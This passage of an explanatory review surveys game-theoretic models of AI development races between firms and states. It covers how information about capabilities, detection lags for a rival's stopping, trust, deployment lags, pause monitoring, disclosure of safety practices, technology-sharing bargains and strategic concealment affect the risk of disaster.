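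Sharing responsibility in this way makes races more dangerous in all three information cases. The effect is clearest when nobody knows any capability, where it multiplies safety by 1 − e(1 − γ). With enmity 0.9 and γ = 0.5, a state's extra precautions count for half as much when it wins. When it loses, they also make the rival's success more likely, but that success is worth only 0.1 to it. Its incentive to take care falls to 55 percent of what it was, and its safety level falls in proportion. In the simulated race at m = 5, the risk rises from about 1 percent to 46 percent.

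Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect, because each state leaves part of the work of preventing a disaster to the other. They compare it to air pollution. States have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxide emissions since 1985, which the researchers attribute to each country keeping a larger share of the benefit from cutting its own sulphur.

Under private information, weak states become more careful when enmity is below its maximum, because their precautions matter even if they lose. Moderately strong states then take the most risk, and they win more often than weak ones. The formula for this case includes luck in the same way as the basic private rule, so the size of the effect is doubtful, but the public-good effect does not depend on it.

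For public information, Emery-Xu and colleagues rely on simulations at m = 5 and m = 10, where the risk rises steadily as the loser's share grows from nothing to half. Enmity increases the risk further, and if the race is decisive and both states' precautions count about equally, the risk can come close to its maximum even when enmity is low. In the forum summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that policymakers worried about disasters caused by losers should pay more attention to the strongest competitors.

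### What the model leaves out

The model takes what states know as given. The draft describes the choice real AI firms face, since publishing and demonstrating their work attracts money and prestige but also helps their competitors.

The model also keeps decisiveness fixed and assumes everyone knows it. In the race for the atomic bomb, decisiveness rose as the research progressed. In the table of public-information races above, a rise from m = 4 to m = 10 increases the risk for the pair with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 from 3 percent to 51 percent. A state that shares its capabilities early, when the outcome is still mostly luck, cannot take that information back if the race becomes more decisive. States might also disagree about how decisive the race is. A state that thinks the outcome is largely chance may still cut its own safety if it believes its rival expects every small lead to count.

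The model also fixes budgets and the number of competitors. Emery-Xu and colleagues justify this by arguing that technology races are usually too short for a state to increase its military budget much. But most states have never started a nuclear weapons programme, and the model cannot explain why, because every state in it must compete. It also cannot show whether a state would leave the race on learning it was far behind, or spend more on learning it was close. Either response would change the effect of openness.

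The states in the model do not make agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that in a race that unfolds over time, states could use information to make their restraint depend on their rival's.

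## How watching each other lets rivals slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. The economists Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why firms that would all like to stop find it so hard.

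Their answer, there and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, depends largely on how soon each firm finds out what the other is doing.

### A race that ends when both firms stop

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance at the same speed until one stops for good. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Development also carries a hazard, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard depends only on the more advanced firm, so it continues if just one firm stops. Once both have stopped, the hazard disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

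In an August 2026 revision of their paper, Fudenberg and Koh explain that they treat a stop as permanent because a firm would have to rebuild costly teams and infrastructure to restart.

A firm that develops for one more moment raises all its future profits by a small percentage but puts all of them at risk. Fudenberg and Koh ask when a firm would stop if it assumed that its rival's technology would stay at its current level. They call this time τR, the first moment at which the hazard is at least as large as the percentage gain in profit per unit of time. The assumption is too optimistic while the rival is still developing, because the rival's progress will reduce the firm's profits. By τR, the risk is too high even for a firm that ignores that progress.

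When each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, no equilibrium takes the technology past τR. Suppose both firms have reached τR and one stops. The other sees this and, since its rival's technology will stay where it is, does best to stop too. The first firm can predict this, so it knows that stopping will end both the race and the risk. If it continued, the added risk would outweigh the added profit, even if its rival stood still. The same argument works for more than two firms. The last firm still developing would stop, so the second-to-last can count on that, and so on back to the first.

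Two equal firms can stop together here because each still has time to respond to the other. In the game of Armstrong and colleagues, such firms would drop every precaution.

Seeing each other stop does not make the race safe, however, because τR can come very late. In one of the paper's examples, each firm earns a share of a market. A firm's own progress increases its profit at a rate of 0.3 by making its product more valuable, and at a further 0.5 by winning customers from a rival that has made equal progress. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4, so it reaches 0.8 after 3.47 units of time. By then, the chance that a disaster has happened is 78 percent. Both firms continue until that time in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh plot for these values. No equilibrium ends before 1.91 units, when the chance that a disaster has happened is 44 percent.

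If the two firms could commit to a common stopping date, they would stop much sooner. Market shares do not change when both firms advance together, so they would weigh only the gain of 0.3 against the hazard and stop after 1.01 units, with a 22 percent chance of disaster. Perfect observation therefore limits the race, but each firm still counts the customers its rival loses as a gain.

### When news of a stop arrives late

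Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a firm learns its rival has stopped only after a random lag. News arrives at a rate ω, so the lag averages 1/ω. A firm that stops first falls behind during the lag, and the hazard continues because its rival is still advancing the technology.

In their worked example, a firm's profit grows at a rate α = 0.5 as its own technology advances and shrinks at a rate β = 0.25 as its rival's does. Firms discount future profits at r = 0.1, and the hazard λ stays at 1. Because λ is larger than α, τR is zero, and each firm would like to stop at once if the other did too. (These numbers break a condition that the paper states for this case, r > α − β, but the values below are finite as long as λ is larger than α.)

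The possible outcomes are easiest to compare as multiples of a firm's current profit:

- If both firms stop together, profits stay level and only discounting reduces their value, so each firm gets 1/0.1 = 10.
- If both race forever, profits grow at 0.25 while discounting and the hazard take away 1.1, so each gets 1/0.85 = 1.18.
- If one stops and the other never notices, the stopped firm's profits shrink at 0.25 on top of the 1.1, and it gets 1/1.35 = 0.74.

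A firm that stops first, against a rival that races until it hears the news, gets

(1 + ω/r) / (r + λ + β + ω)

| Mean detection lag | Value of stopping first | Value of racing forever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.68 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 1.18 |
| 15 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 20 | 1.07 | 1.18 |

The two values are equal when the news rate is rα/(λ − α + β), which is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15, a mean lag of 15 units of time. If the mean lag is longer than that, neither firm gains by stopping first against a rival that races until it learns the other has stopped. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain. Stopping together at once is also an equilibrium, so disaster is not inevitable. If the mean lag is shorter than 15 units, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium.

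A lag of 15 units is very long in a race that lasts one unit on average before disaster strikes. A firm that stops first has only a one in 16 chance that its rival hears of it in time. Stopping first still breaks even because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that firms can tolerate longer lags when the technology is more dangerous or when a rival's progress hurts them more, since both make racing less attractive. Impatient firms need faster news, so if r were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the critical lag would fall from 15 units to 3.

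Even when news is fast enough to rule out endless racing, each firm would rather stop second. With a mean lag of 1, a firm that stops first gets 4.68, while a firm that keeps developing after its rival stops, until it hears the news, gets 6.88. Both firms may therefore hold out for a while, in what economists call a war of attrition. The gain from holding out shrinks as the lag gets shorter. At a mean lag of 0.01, stopping second is worth only about 0.07 more than stopping first, whereas each unit of time that both firms delay loses them most of the value of stopping together. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with sufficiently fast news, the expected time by which firms overshoot τR is at most of the same order as the mean lag.

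### Doubting that the rival would ever stop

So far, each firm has been sure that its rival would stop once stopping was in its interest. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be a type that never stops. They define trust as the odds a firm places on its rival not being this type. Odds of 0.09 mean about an 8 percent chance that the rival would ever stop.

Given these doubts, firms can coordinate in two ways. They can stop at the same moment, each hoping that the other has done so, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it hears. Faster news makes it safer to stop first, because a rival willing to follow will do so sooner. But it also makes a planned joint stop harder to keep, because a firm loses little by continuing to develop until it confirms that its rival has stopped.

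The table gives a firm's expected payoff in the same example at odds of 0.09. In the "wait for news" column, the rival stops at the agreed moment if it is the type that would ever stop, and the firm continues until it hears that the rival has stopped.

| Mean lag | Stop together | Wait for news | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
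| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a mean news lag of 3, each firm does better by stopping with its rival than by waiting, so a joint stop is an equilibrium, although racing forever is one as well. With a mean lag of 1, waiting is better, so neither firm keeps to a joint stop. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a mean lag of 0.5, stopping first is slightly better than racing, and some cooperation returns. The changes happen at mean lags of about 2.3 and 0.56, or news rates of about 0.43 and 1.79.

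Fudenberg and Koh divide trust into three zones. In the low zone, firms race to ruin in every equilibrium. In the middle zone, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. In the high zone, two firms that are both willing to stop might still race forever, but the probability of this has an upper limit that falls with the square of the odds. The middle zone can disappear when news is fast, as in the last two rows of the table.

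The cooperation that returns at a lag of 0.5 is weaker than the cooperation that disappeared. Firms no longer stop at the same moment, because each still does better by waiting than by stopping jointly, so one has to stop first. The chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 90 percent at this lag, and at most about 30 percent even with instant news. If there is an even chance that a rival would stop, however, instant news lowers that maximum to about 0.2 percent.

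In the example, faster news can end the joint stop without making it worthwhile to stop first only if a firm thinks its rival has between about a 7 and 12 percent chance of ever stopping. Above that range, as news gets faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile before joint stopping breaks down. This narrow range would shift with other profits and hazards, but the example gives little reason to keep rivals uninformed in general. A firm that trusts its rival somewhat more gains from faster news, and one that trusts it much less will race unless news is very fast, and perhaps even then.

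### Slowing down without stopping

In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to pace the frontier, meaning to slow development so that safety research could keep up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model this kind of restraint. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Safety research sets a capability threshold that rises at a constant speed g, below the firms' top speed. There is no risk while neither firm's capability exceeds the threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, both firms face a hazard that can grow with the leader's distance above the threshold.

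If two firms race, both develop at full speed forever. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level with each other and with the safety threshold advance at g, the pace of safety research, so they never face any risk. A firm that has fallen behind develops at full speed to catch up. The leader can let it catch up, by pausing or slowing to g, or keep racing.

With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and a constant hazard above the threshold, racing together increases each firm's profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 compared with pacing together. If the hazard is below 0.5, both firms are better off racing and would not want an agreement to slow down.

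If a firm slows down alone to the pace of safety research, its rival keeps developing, so slowing down costs the firm (1 − g)α = 1 in profit growth. When the hazard is above 1, a leader on the safety threshold gains by slowing down for a time even if its rival never does, so racing in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium. When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, both firms prefer pacing together, but neither wants to slow down if its rival always races, so pacing and racing are both equilibria. When the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, the same limits apply to what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

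At a hazard of 0.9, pacing from the threshold is worth 0.4 times current profit and racing is worth 0.3448. Suppose one firm is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1 and slows down to let its rival catch up. If the rival then resumes racing, the leader gets 0.3396, slightly less than if it had never slowed. If the rival paces instead, the leader gets about 0.370, more than it would from racing.

It also matters when the firms begin pacing. If they are level but already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety research catches up, and the hazard continues while they wait. In this example, they would rather race forever if they are more than 0.06 above the threshold, a gap that safety research closes in 0.12 units of time. After even a short race, two firms that could have paced from the start may find that restraint is no longer worth the wait.

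Firms can also make their restraint depend on everything that has happened before. Fudenberg and Koh show that permanent pacing is possible whenever it is worth at least as much as racing at every point, provided the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Each firm paces as long as the other always has, and both race forever after any departure. The threat to race is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

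Watching each other can also support less careful arrangements. For some intermediate levels of risk, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which each firm in turn races ahead of safety research while the other waits. Both earn more than they would from pacing, but they run a risk of disaster that pacing avoids. Observation makes it easier for firms to keep a bargain, and they may choose one that is better for them than for everyone else.

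### How long a firm can hide its progress

A release shows rivals only what a firm could do some time ago, so Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag, L. An internal model becomes public, earns profits and creates risk only after L units of time. Each firm knows its own progress but learns of its rival's only after this lag.

Suppose both firms have been pacing and one secretly switches to full speed. Its rival keeps pacing for L units of time, until it sees the first of the stronger models and starts to race. By then the cheater has a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival never closes because no firm can go faster than full speed. The cheater earns higher profits until a disaster ends them. A longer lag makes cheating more profitable because it gives the cheater a larger lead.

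With the same values and a hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth

B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9

The first term is what the cheater earns while its rival still paces, and the second is what it earns once both race. With no deployment lag, the cheater's total payoff B is 0.345, less than the 0.4 from pacing. As the lag L grows, B rises towards 0.417. It reaches 0.4 when e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, which gives L* = 0.61. Pacing is therefore an equilibrium if the lag is 0.61 or less, but not if it is longer.

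The same calculation for other hazards gives the longest lag that pacing can survive.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest deployment lag, L* |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing is impossible |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

Openness about internal progress therefore matters most when the risk is moderate. If the hazard is small, firms prefer to race even when they can fully see each other's progress, and if it is large enough, the danger alone keeps them from cheating. Firms may still race even when the lag is short. Racing is an equilibrium at every lag and every hazard because, from an even start, a firm cannot reduce the risk by slowing down alone.

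If one unit of time is ten years, the firms discount at 30 percent a year, their own progress at full speed increases their profits at 20 percent a year, and they face a hazard of 9 percent a year once they pass the threshold. They could slow down together with a deployment lag of up to about six years, far longer than any AI developer has held back a model. But the longest workable lag depends heavily on how much each firm's progress reduces its rival's profits. Suppose a firm's own progress increases its profits at 200 percent a year and its rival's reduces them at 190 percent, so that progress by both is worth no more than before. The longest lag then falls to about two months. The same delay between building and releasing a model could therefore prevent restraint in some markets but not others, and nobody has measured these rates for AI developers.

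Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through outside evaluators who work inside the company. This shortens the lag only if the evaluators' findings reach the rival. The two firms in their model are exactly level, and seeing each other's capability helps them because each can tell whether the other has kept its pace. This differs from the static models, where such information can be harmful when rivals are close.

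### What the two papers leave out

Both papers assume that the firms know the hazard and agree on it. In the example from *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that believed the hazard was 0.4 instead of 1 would keep developing whatever its rival did, since progress increases its profits at a rate of 0.5. To its rival, it would look just like the type that never stops. Rational, honest firms could therefore end up in the low-trust zone because they disagree about the danger. Faster news of what a rival does would not settle that disagreement.

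Rivals must also be able to see each other's restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, no firm can pretend to stop, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, every internal model becomes public after the same fixed lag. The news would be much less useful if a firm could fake a stop or hide its best models for as long as it liked, and checking such claims is a separate problem. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also assumes that a hidden model brings neither profit nor risk until its release. A developer that used an unreleased model to speed up its own research would have more to gain from cheating than the formula for L* accounts for. If the model were dangerous to train or use internally, a disaster could happen before the rival learned anything.

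Each paper studies two firms. The argument for τR also covers larger groups if everyone sees every stop immediately, but the results on lags and trust do not. Trust would probably be harder to establish with more rivals. If a firm has four rivals and thinks each is 90 percent likely to stop when the others do, the chance that all four would stop is only 66 percent.

At the end of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a risk that persists after everyone has stopped. Stopping no longer lets a firm escape the risk, so its only reason to stop is that the hazard grows. In the example, where the hazard is constant, neither firm would ever stop, even with instant news. A higher hazard can then lengthen the race, because firms that already expect disaster have little to lose by continuing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, capabilities above the safety threshold also remain dangerous during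 a pause, but safety research eventually removes the risk.

If firms can restart, τR is no longer a limit. Rivals' threats to resume development could sustain a longer race or support stopping earlier than τR. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that if the second firm's technology also adds to the risk, a firm that stops makes the race safer for its rival, and so may encourage the rival to race longer.

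They also assume that conditions stay the same throughout a pause, including the firms' top speed. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, drops this assumption for a pause between two countries. Chips and data centres keep accumulating while development stands still, so a country that secretly restarts can advance faster the longer the pause has lasted. In his example, a follower that begins six months behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, partly because most of its early progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.74 months.

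The leader therefore has less and less time to respond to a secret restart, and deterring one takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the response time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can last 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, the countries cannot sustain a pause at all. At the original cost, matching, verified safety research on both sides extends the pause from 18.9 months to 25.5. These figures depend on national payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan assumes for illustration. He applies the test to a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which the United States and China would pause development in 2035 and restart in 2040. With his numbers, even the cheaper monitoring would support only about half of that pause.

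## Disclosing safety practices instead of capabilities

In the static race models, rivals learning each other's capabilities causes harm, so a developer might disclose its safety practices but not its capabilities. Safety disclosure covers the tests it runs, the techniques it uses to control its models, how long it waits before a release, and evidence that it does all this. Capability disclosure covers what its systems can do and how soon it expects better ones.

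### Which kinds of openness help

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom assesses each kind of openness separately. He worries most about sharing source code and algorithms. If every developer can use the same ones, only computing power and data separate them, and the race becomes closer. In a close race, a leader that needs six months after its system works to build and test a way of controlling it could lose its lead to a less careful developer. A leader would face the same problem if the safe version of its system ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

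Bostrom writes that sharing safety techniques seems "unambiguously good", at least if it does not reveal too much else. Outsiders can then help improve the techniques, and he suspects that safety research needs their help more than capability research does. A team gets plenty of objective feedback about what its system can do but much less about whether the system is safe, so it can fool itself more easily about safety. He also welcomes openness about goals and governance, because rivals who expect to gain from each other's success have less reason to rush. In the race model, such openness would lower enmity.

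He is undecided about disclosing capabilities. Openness about them would help governments and the public prepare, and better forecasts of the risk might bring more investment in safety when it is most needed. He weighs this against the 2013 result, which he attributes to "one simple model". Since that result depends on µ and enmity, his case for sharing safety techniques is stronger than the case for hiding capabilities.

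### How visible precautions build trust

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain why a company might want its rivals to see its precautions. In their game, each of two companies either develops responsibly or cuts corners. If a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, it should be careful itself when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

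Here a is its payoff if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if only its rival is, and d if neither is.

Suppose a company gets 10 if it and its rival are both careful, 0 if only the rival cuts corners, 8 if only the company itself does, and 4 if both do. If the company thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, being careful is worth 10p on average and cutting corners is worth 4 + 4p, so the company is careful only if p is above two thirds. Two companies that each put p at one half will both cut corners, although both would prefer a race in which everyone is careful. If each can see the other's precautions and believes what it sees, p can rise above two thirds, and suspicion no longer leads them to cut corners.

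Shared safety methods change the payoffs. If a joint technique makes it easier to be careful, a company that turns out to be the only careful one loses less. Raising b from 0 to 2 lowers the necessary trust from two thirds to one half.

Askell and colleagues do not recommend full openness, because companies may have good reasons to withhold private data, code tied to their own infrastructure and models that are easy to misuse. Companies could still explain their release decisions, let outsiders visit their laboratories and pay people to find flaws in particular systems. Askell and colleagues suggest that rivals open up gradually and in turn, so that each has less to gain from backing out at any one stage.

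Disclosure can also destroy trust. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that safety practices for AI models that anyone can download differ significantly between developers and between jurisdictions. If disclosure confirms a careful developer's suspicion that a rival is lax, that developer might cut corners too.

Trust also doesn't help if a company gains more by exploiting a careful rival than by being careful too. If c is 12 in the example, the company does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does. Askell and colleagues add that in some games, which they call anti-coordination games, more trust makes a company less careful. If c is 12 and b is 6, the company prefers to do the opposite of what its rival does, so it takes precautions only if it thinks the rival is less than 50% likely to take them.

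### A careful rival as an opening to overtake

In the basic race game, a team that sees an equally strong rival take full precautions can win by taking very slightly fewer. The consequences depend on whether the rival can still change its own precautions.

In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, two equal rivals with enmity 0.5 and decisiveness m = 10 both settle at a safety level of 0.4. If one team publicly and irreversibly commits to full safety, the other team's best reply is a safety level of about 0.89. The uncommitted team then wins three times in four, and the risk of disaster falls from 60 percent to about 8 percent. The committed team's expected payoff rises from 0.3 to about 0.59 because, although it loses more often, its rival is much more careful.

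Visible precautions do the most good when a team cannot easily drop them. A report on last month's safety tests shows rivals what a developer did, but it does not stop the developer from running fewer tests next month.

Precautions can also reveal capability. Under the private-information rule with enmity 0.5, a rival that sees a safety level of 0.6 can work out that the team's capability is 0.9. A rival with a capability of 0.7 would know that it could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to it, compared with 0.3 for losing. A developer can show its precautions without revealing its capability only if the precautions do not depend on its capability, for example because every developer follows the same standard.

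Even if a developer publishes its safety precautions, its rivals may still overestimate its capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which an actor that makes this mistake may put too much into speed, which raises the risk.

### Trading technology for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a preliminary draft, studies a bargain in which the leader shares some technology and the laggard gives up the dangerous line of research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

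In their model, two states accumulate basic AI knowledge one discovery at a time. Both earn money from discoveries they have in common, and the leader earns more from those only it has. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Neither state can predict when a discovery will turn out to be transformative AI. That discovery ends the race, and in every period afterward the winner benefits and the loser is harmed.

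Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either cheats, both race from then on. The laggard gets tested technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's accidents. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first and no longer has to fear accidents in the laggard's laboratories.

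In one of the paper's examples, a state earns 0.9 per period from a discovery that it alone has, or 0.45 if both states have it. Transformative AI is worth 1 per period to the winner and -4 to the loser. A period of research costs a state 1 and has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery, and one new discovery in ten is transformative. Each state's research does 0.25 of expected accident damage per period to both states, and future payoffs lose 5 percent of their value per period.

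These rules give the following present values, which exclude income from knowledge the states already have. The leader's figures apply just after it makes a discovery.

| Gap in discoveries | Laggard keeps the bargain | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader stops sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 |

At a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. At a gap of three, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself, since each one it shares lowers its payoff by 0.45 in every later period. Both keep the bargain only at a gap of two, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

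The effect requires high stakes. If losing the race lowered a state's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader would always refuse because it would have less to fear from a race. The basic discoveries must also be moderately valuable. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even without a bargain, and if they are worth too much, both states race whatever the gap.

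If the leader offers money instead of technology and keeps its discoveries to itself, it may get so far ahead that the laggard can no longer threaten to race. The leader then has no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that foresees this may never agree to stop. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can still threaten to race, though Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only payments work.

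Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Other states, some of them capable of building a bomb, wanted something in return, and the final version of June 1968 promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager concede that, according to some studies, states that receive such help are more likely to pursue weapons.

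This bargain requires more openness about capabilities than publishing only precautions allows. The leader shares discoveries, and both states need to know the gap between them fairly accurately, because a difference of one discovery can make the bargain fail. In Stafford and Trager's model, if the laggard can do research in secret, the bargain can still hold when transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely or very harmful. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it can promise to share one at fixed intervals. But after a run of bad luck it may have nothing left to share, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating.

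### When safety research also speeds development

Some safety work makes systems more capable, so a published safety technique may help rivals go faster. Askell and colleagues allow for this, since they assume only that money spent on responsible development adds less to speed than money spent elsewhere.

If the technique strengthens every developer equally, the gap between them stays the same, and so does the leader's safety level when capabilities are public. The risk of disaster rises when the leader already uses the technique and only the laggard gains. For example, if enmity is 0.5 and the leader's capability is 0.9, publication that raises a laggard's capability from 0.7 to 0.8 increases the risk from 60 to 80 percent.

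It does little harm to safety if a leader withholds safety techniques that also speed up development, because other developers have their own reasons to look for them. Safety techniques that only add development time are more important to share, and they give a laggard less help in catching up.

### What a safety report gives away

Safety evidence and capability evidence are sometimes the same measurements. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic covered how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters for safety because faster research leaves less time to catch problems, but it also shows how fast Anthropic is moving in the race. Anthropic's redactions protected its lead but left rivals with less evidence for judging METR's conclusions.

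Other disclosures reveal much less. Rivals learn very little about how strong Anthropic's new models are from its promised 14-day wait, for example. Precautions taken in response to test results reveal more, since a new safeguard against a particular misuse suggests that the model can help with that misuse.

Developers can therefore publish procedures in full, including in any safety framework the law requires, and share the results with fewer people. Bostrom suggests a trusted neutral body that could monitor progress at several organisations and help them coordinate at key points. Rivals would then have to rely on that body's judgement.

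### When safer technology invites less care

The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) opens with a hypothetical in which researchers find a fairly cheap way to align many, but not all, AI systems and tell every developer about it. The app lets users explore whether the systems would then be safer, since developers might respond by taking fewer precautions, a reaction known as risk compensation.

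In Armstrong and colleagues' game, the effect of disclosing a safety technique on the risk of disaster depends on what the technique does and who has it. The table gives this risk for two techniques when information is public and enmity is 0.5. One technique halves the speed that developers give up for each precaution, and the other halves the risk that remains at any given safety level.

| Capabilities | No new technique | Both have the technique that halves the cost | Both have the technique that halves the risk | Only the leader has the technique that halves the risk |
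|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 against 0.89 | 98% | 96% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.9 against 0.7 | 60% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.9 against 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of a paper co-written by Trager and Emery-Xu, defines the safety tax as the performance that developers give up for safety. Lowering this tax never raises the risk in this model, so a technique that lowers it is a good candidate for publication.

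A technique that halves the remaining risk makes close races much safer but the lopsided race more dangerous. Without the technique, the weaker team could overtake a fully careful leader only by cutting its safety below 0.4, and it prefers the payoff of 0.5 from losing safely. With the technique, the same gamble is worth almost 0.7. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.6 to keep the weaker team from overtaking, which leaves a 20 percent risk.

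Giving this technique only to the leader is safer in all three races. The laggard gains no new benefit from cutting corners, and losing to a safer leader is less bad. In their forum summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest sharing safety knowledge with the leader, but for races in which losers can cause disasters too. By contrast, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for careful developers do not reliably promote safety when their competitors are almost as careful.

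Some laboratories may also not use a published technique. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a forum post ("p doom" is the probability of an AI catastrophe), argues that financial incentives may lead reckless laboratories to reject even convincing safety research, while cautious ones are more likely to accept it because of their leaders' values. In the table's terms, this helps if the cautious laboratory is ahead. If it is behind and only it adopts the technique that halves the risk, the risk in the race of 0.9 against 0.3 rises from 0 to 40 percent, because the leader cuts its precautions to stay ahead and has no new technique to compensate.

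## Hiding, signaling and bluffing about progress

The race models discussed so far fix in advance what each competitor knows, but real competitors can publish a result, hide it or claim one they do not have. A developer considers how its rivals will react to its choice, and the rivals consider why it made that choice. How much rivals know therefore depends partly on what competitors do during the race, so comparing private with public information can mislead if it ignores what they would have revealed or hidden anyway.

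### What silence gives away

Economists first worked out what silence reveals by studying sellers. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) describes a salesman who has several facts about a product and earns more when the customer buys more. The salesman can withhold facts but cannot lie, perhaps because the customer can check what he says. Milgrom shows that in equilibrium the salesman discloses everything that matters to the customer, and credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

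Suppose an AI company's strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each company can prove its strength to investors at no cost. If investors assumed a silent company was average, at 0.5, every company above 0.5 would prove its strength. The silent companies would then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would prove theirs too, and so on until only the very weakest had nothing to gain. Economists call this process unraveling. Investors end up correctly assuming that any silent company is among the weakest.

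This argument depends on several conditions that technology races often don't meet. If it held in these races, developers would hardly ever keep their progress secret, and a developer that said nothing about its new model would be admitting that the model was poor.

One assumption is that the audience can tell when someone is withholding evidence. But a silent company may not have run the tests. If a quarter of the companies in the example have no evidence to show, investors value a silent company at one third, and companies with evidence of a lower value also stay silent. If only 4 percent lack evidence, the cutoff drops to one sixth. Milgrom suggests studying a case like this but does not pursue it. He shows that a salesman whose customer can take in only a few facts will report the most favourable ones. Similarly, a developer that publishes five test results out of fifty has probably picked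 its best five.

Disclosure must also not put the discloser at a disadvantage. In a race, proof that a method works may help a rival copy it, or at least show the rival that the method is worth looking for.

Finally, a developer doesn't always want a rival to think it is strong, whereas the salesman always wants the customer to think well of his product. In the game of Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity at 0.5, revealing capabilities lowers the payoff of a team with capability 0.9 when its rival has 0.7 and raises it when its rival has 0.3. The loser's payoff also falls from 0.3 to 0.2 in the close race and rises from 0.3 to 0.5 in the lopsided one. With hindsight, both teams would want to keep a close race secret and make a lopsided one public.

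### Concealing a breakthrough

Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, model two firms racing to develop a product such as a vaccine. The first to finish takes the whole prize. Each firm can work with an old technology or first search for a faster one, as some vaccine makers did with messenger RNA. A firm that finds the faster technology must decide whether to keep it secret or patent it. A patent is public, and its holder can license the technology to the rival for a fee.

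Suppose finding the new technology takes five years on average, and finishing the product takes ten years on average with the old technology and two with the new one. A firm that learns its rival has the new technology should stop searching for it and rush to finish with the old one, because the rival will probably finish before the search succeeds. Kim and Poggi call this falling back. A firm that doesn't know its rival has the new technology keeps searching for it.

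The table gives expected payoffs from the moment one firm finds the new technology, if the other has not found it yet.

| Choice | Who gets the payoff | Prize of 30 | Prize of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent and license | Finder | 24.7 | 83.0 |
| Patent and license | Rival | 3.3 | 15.0 |
| Conceal | Finder | 24.0 | 84.0 |
| Conceal | Rival | 2.6 | 12.6 |

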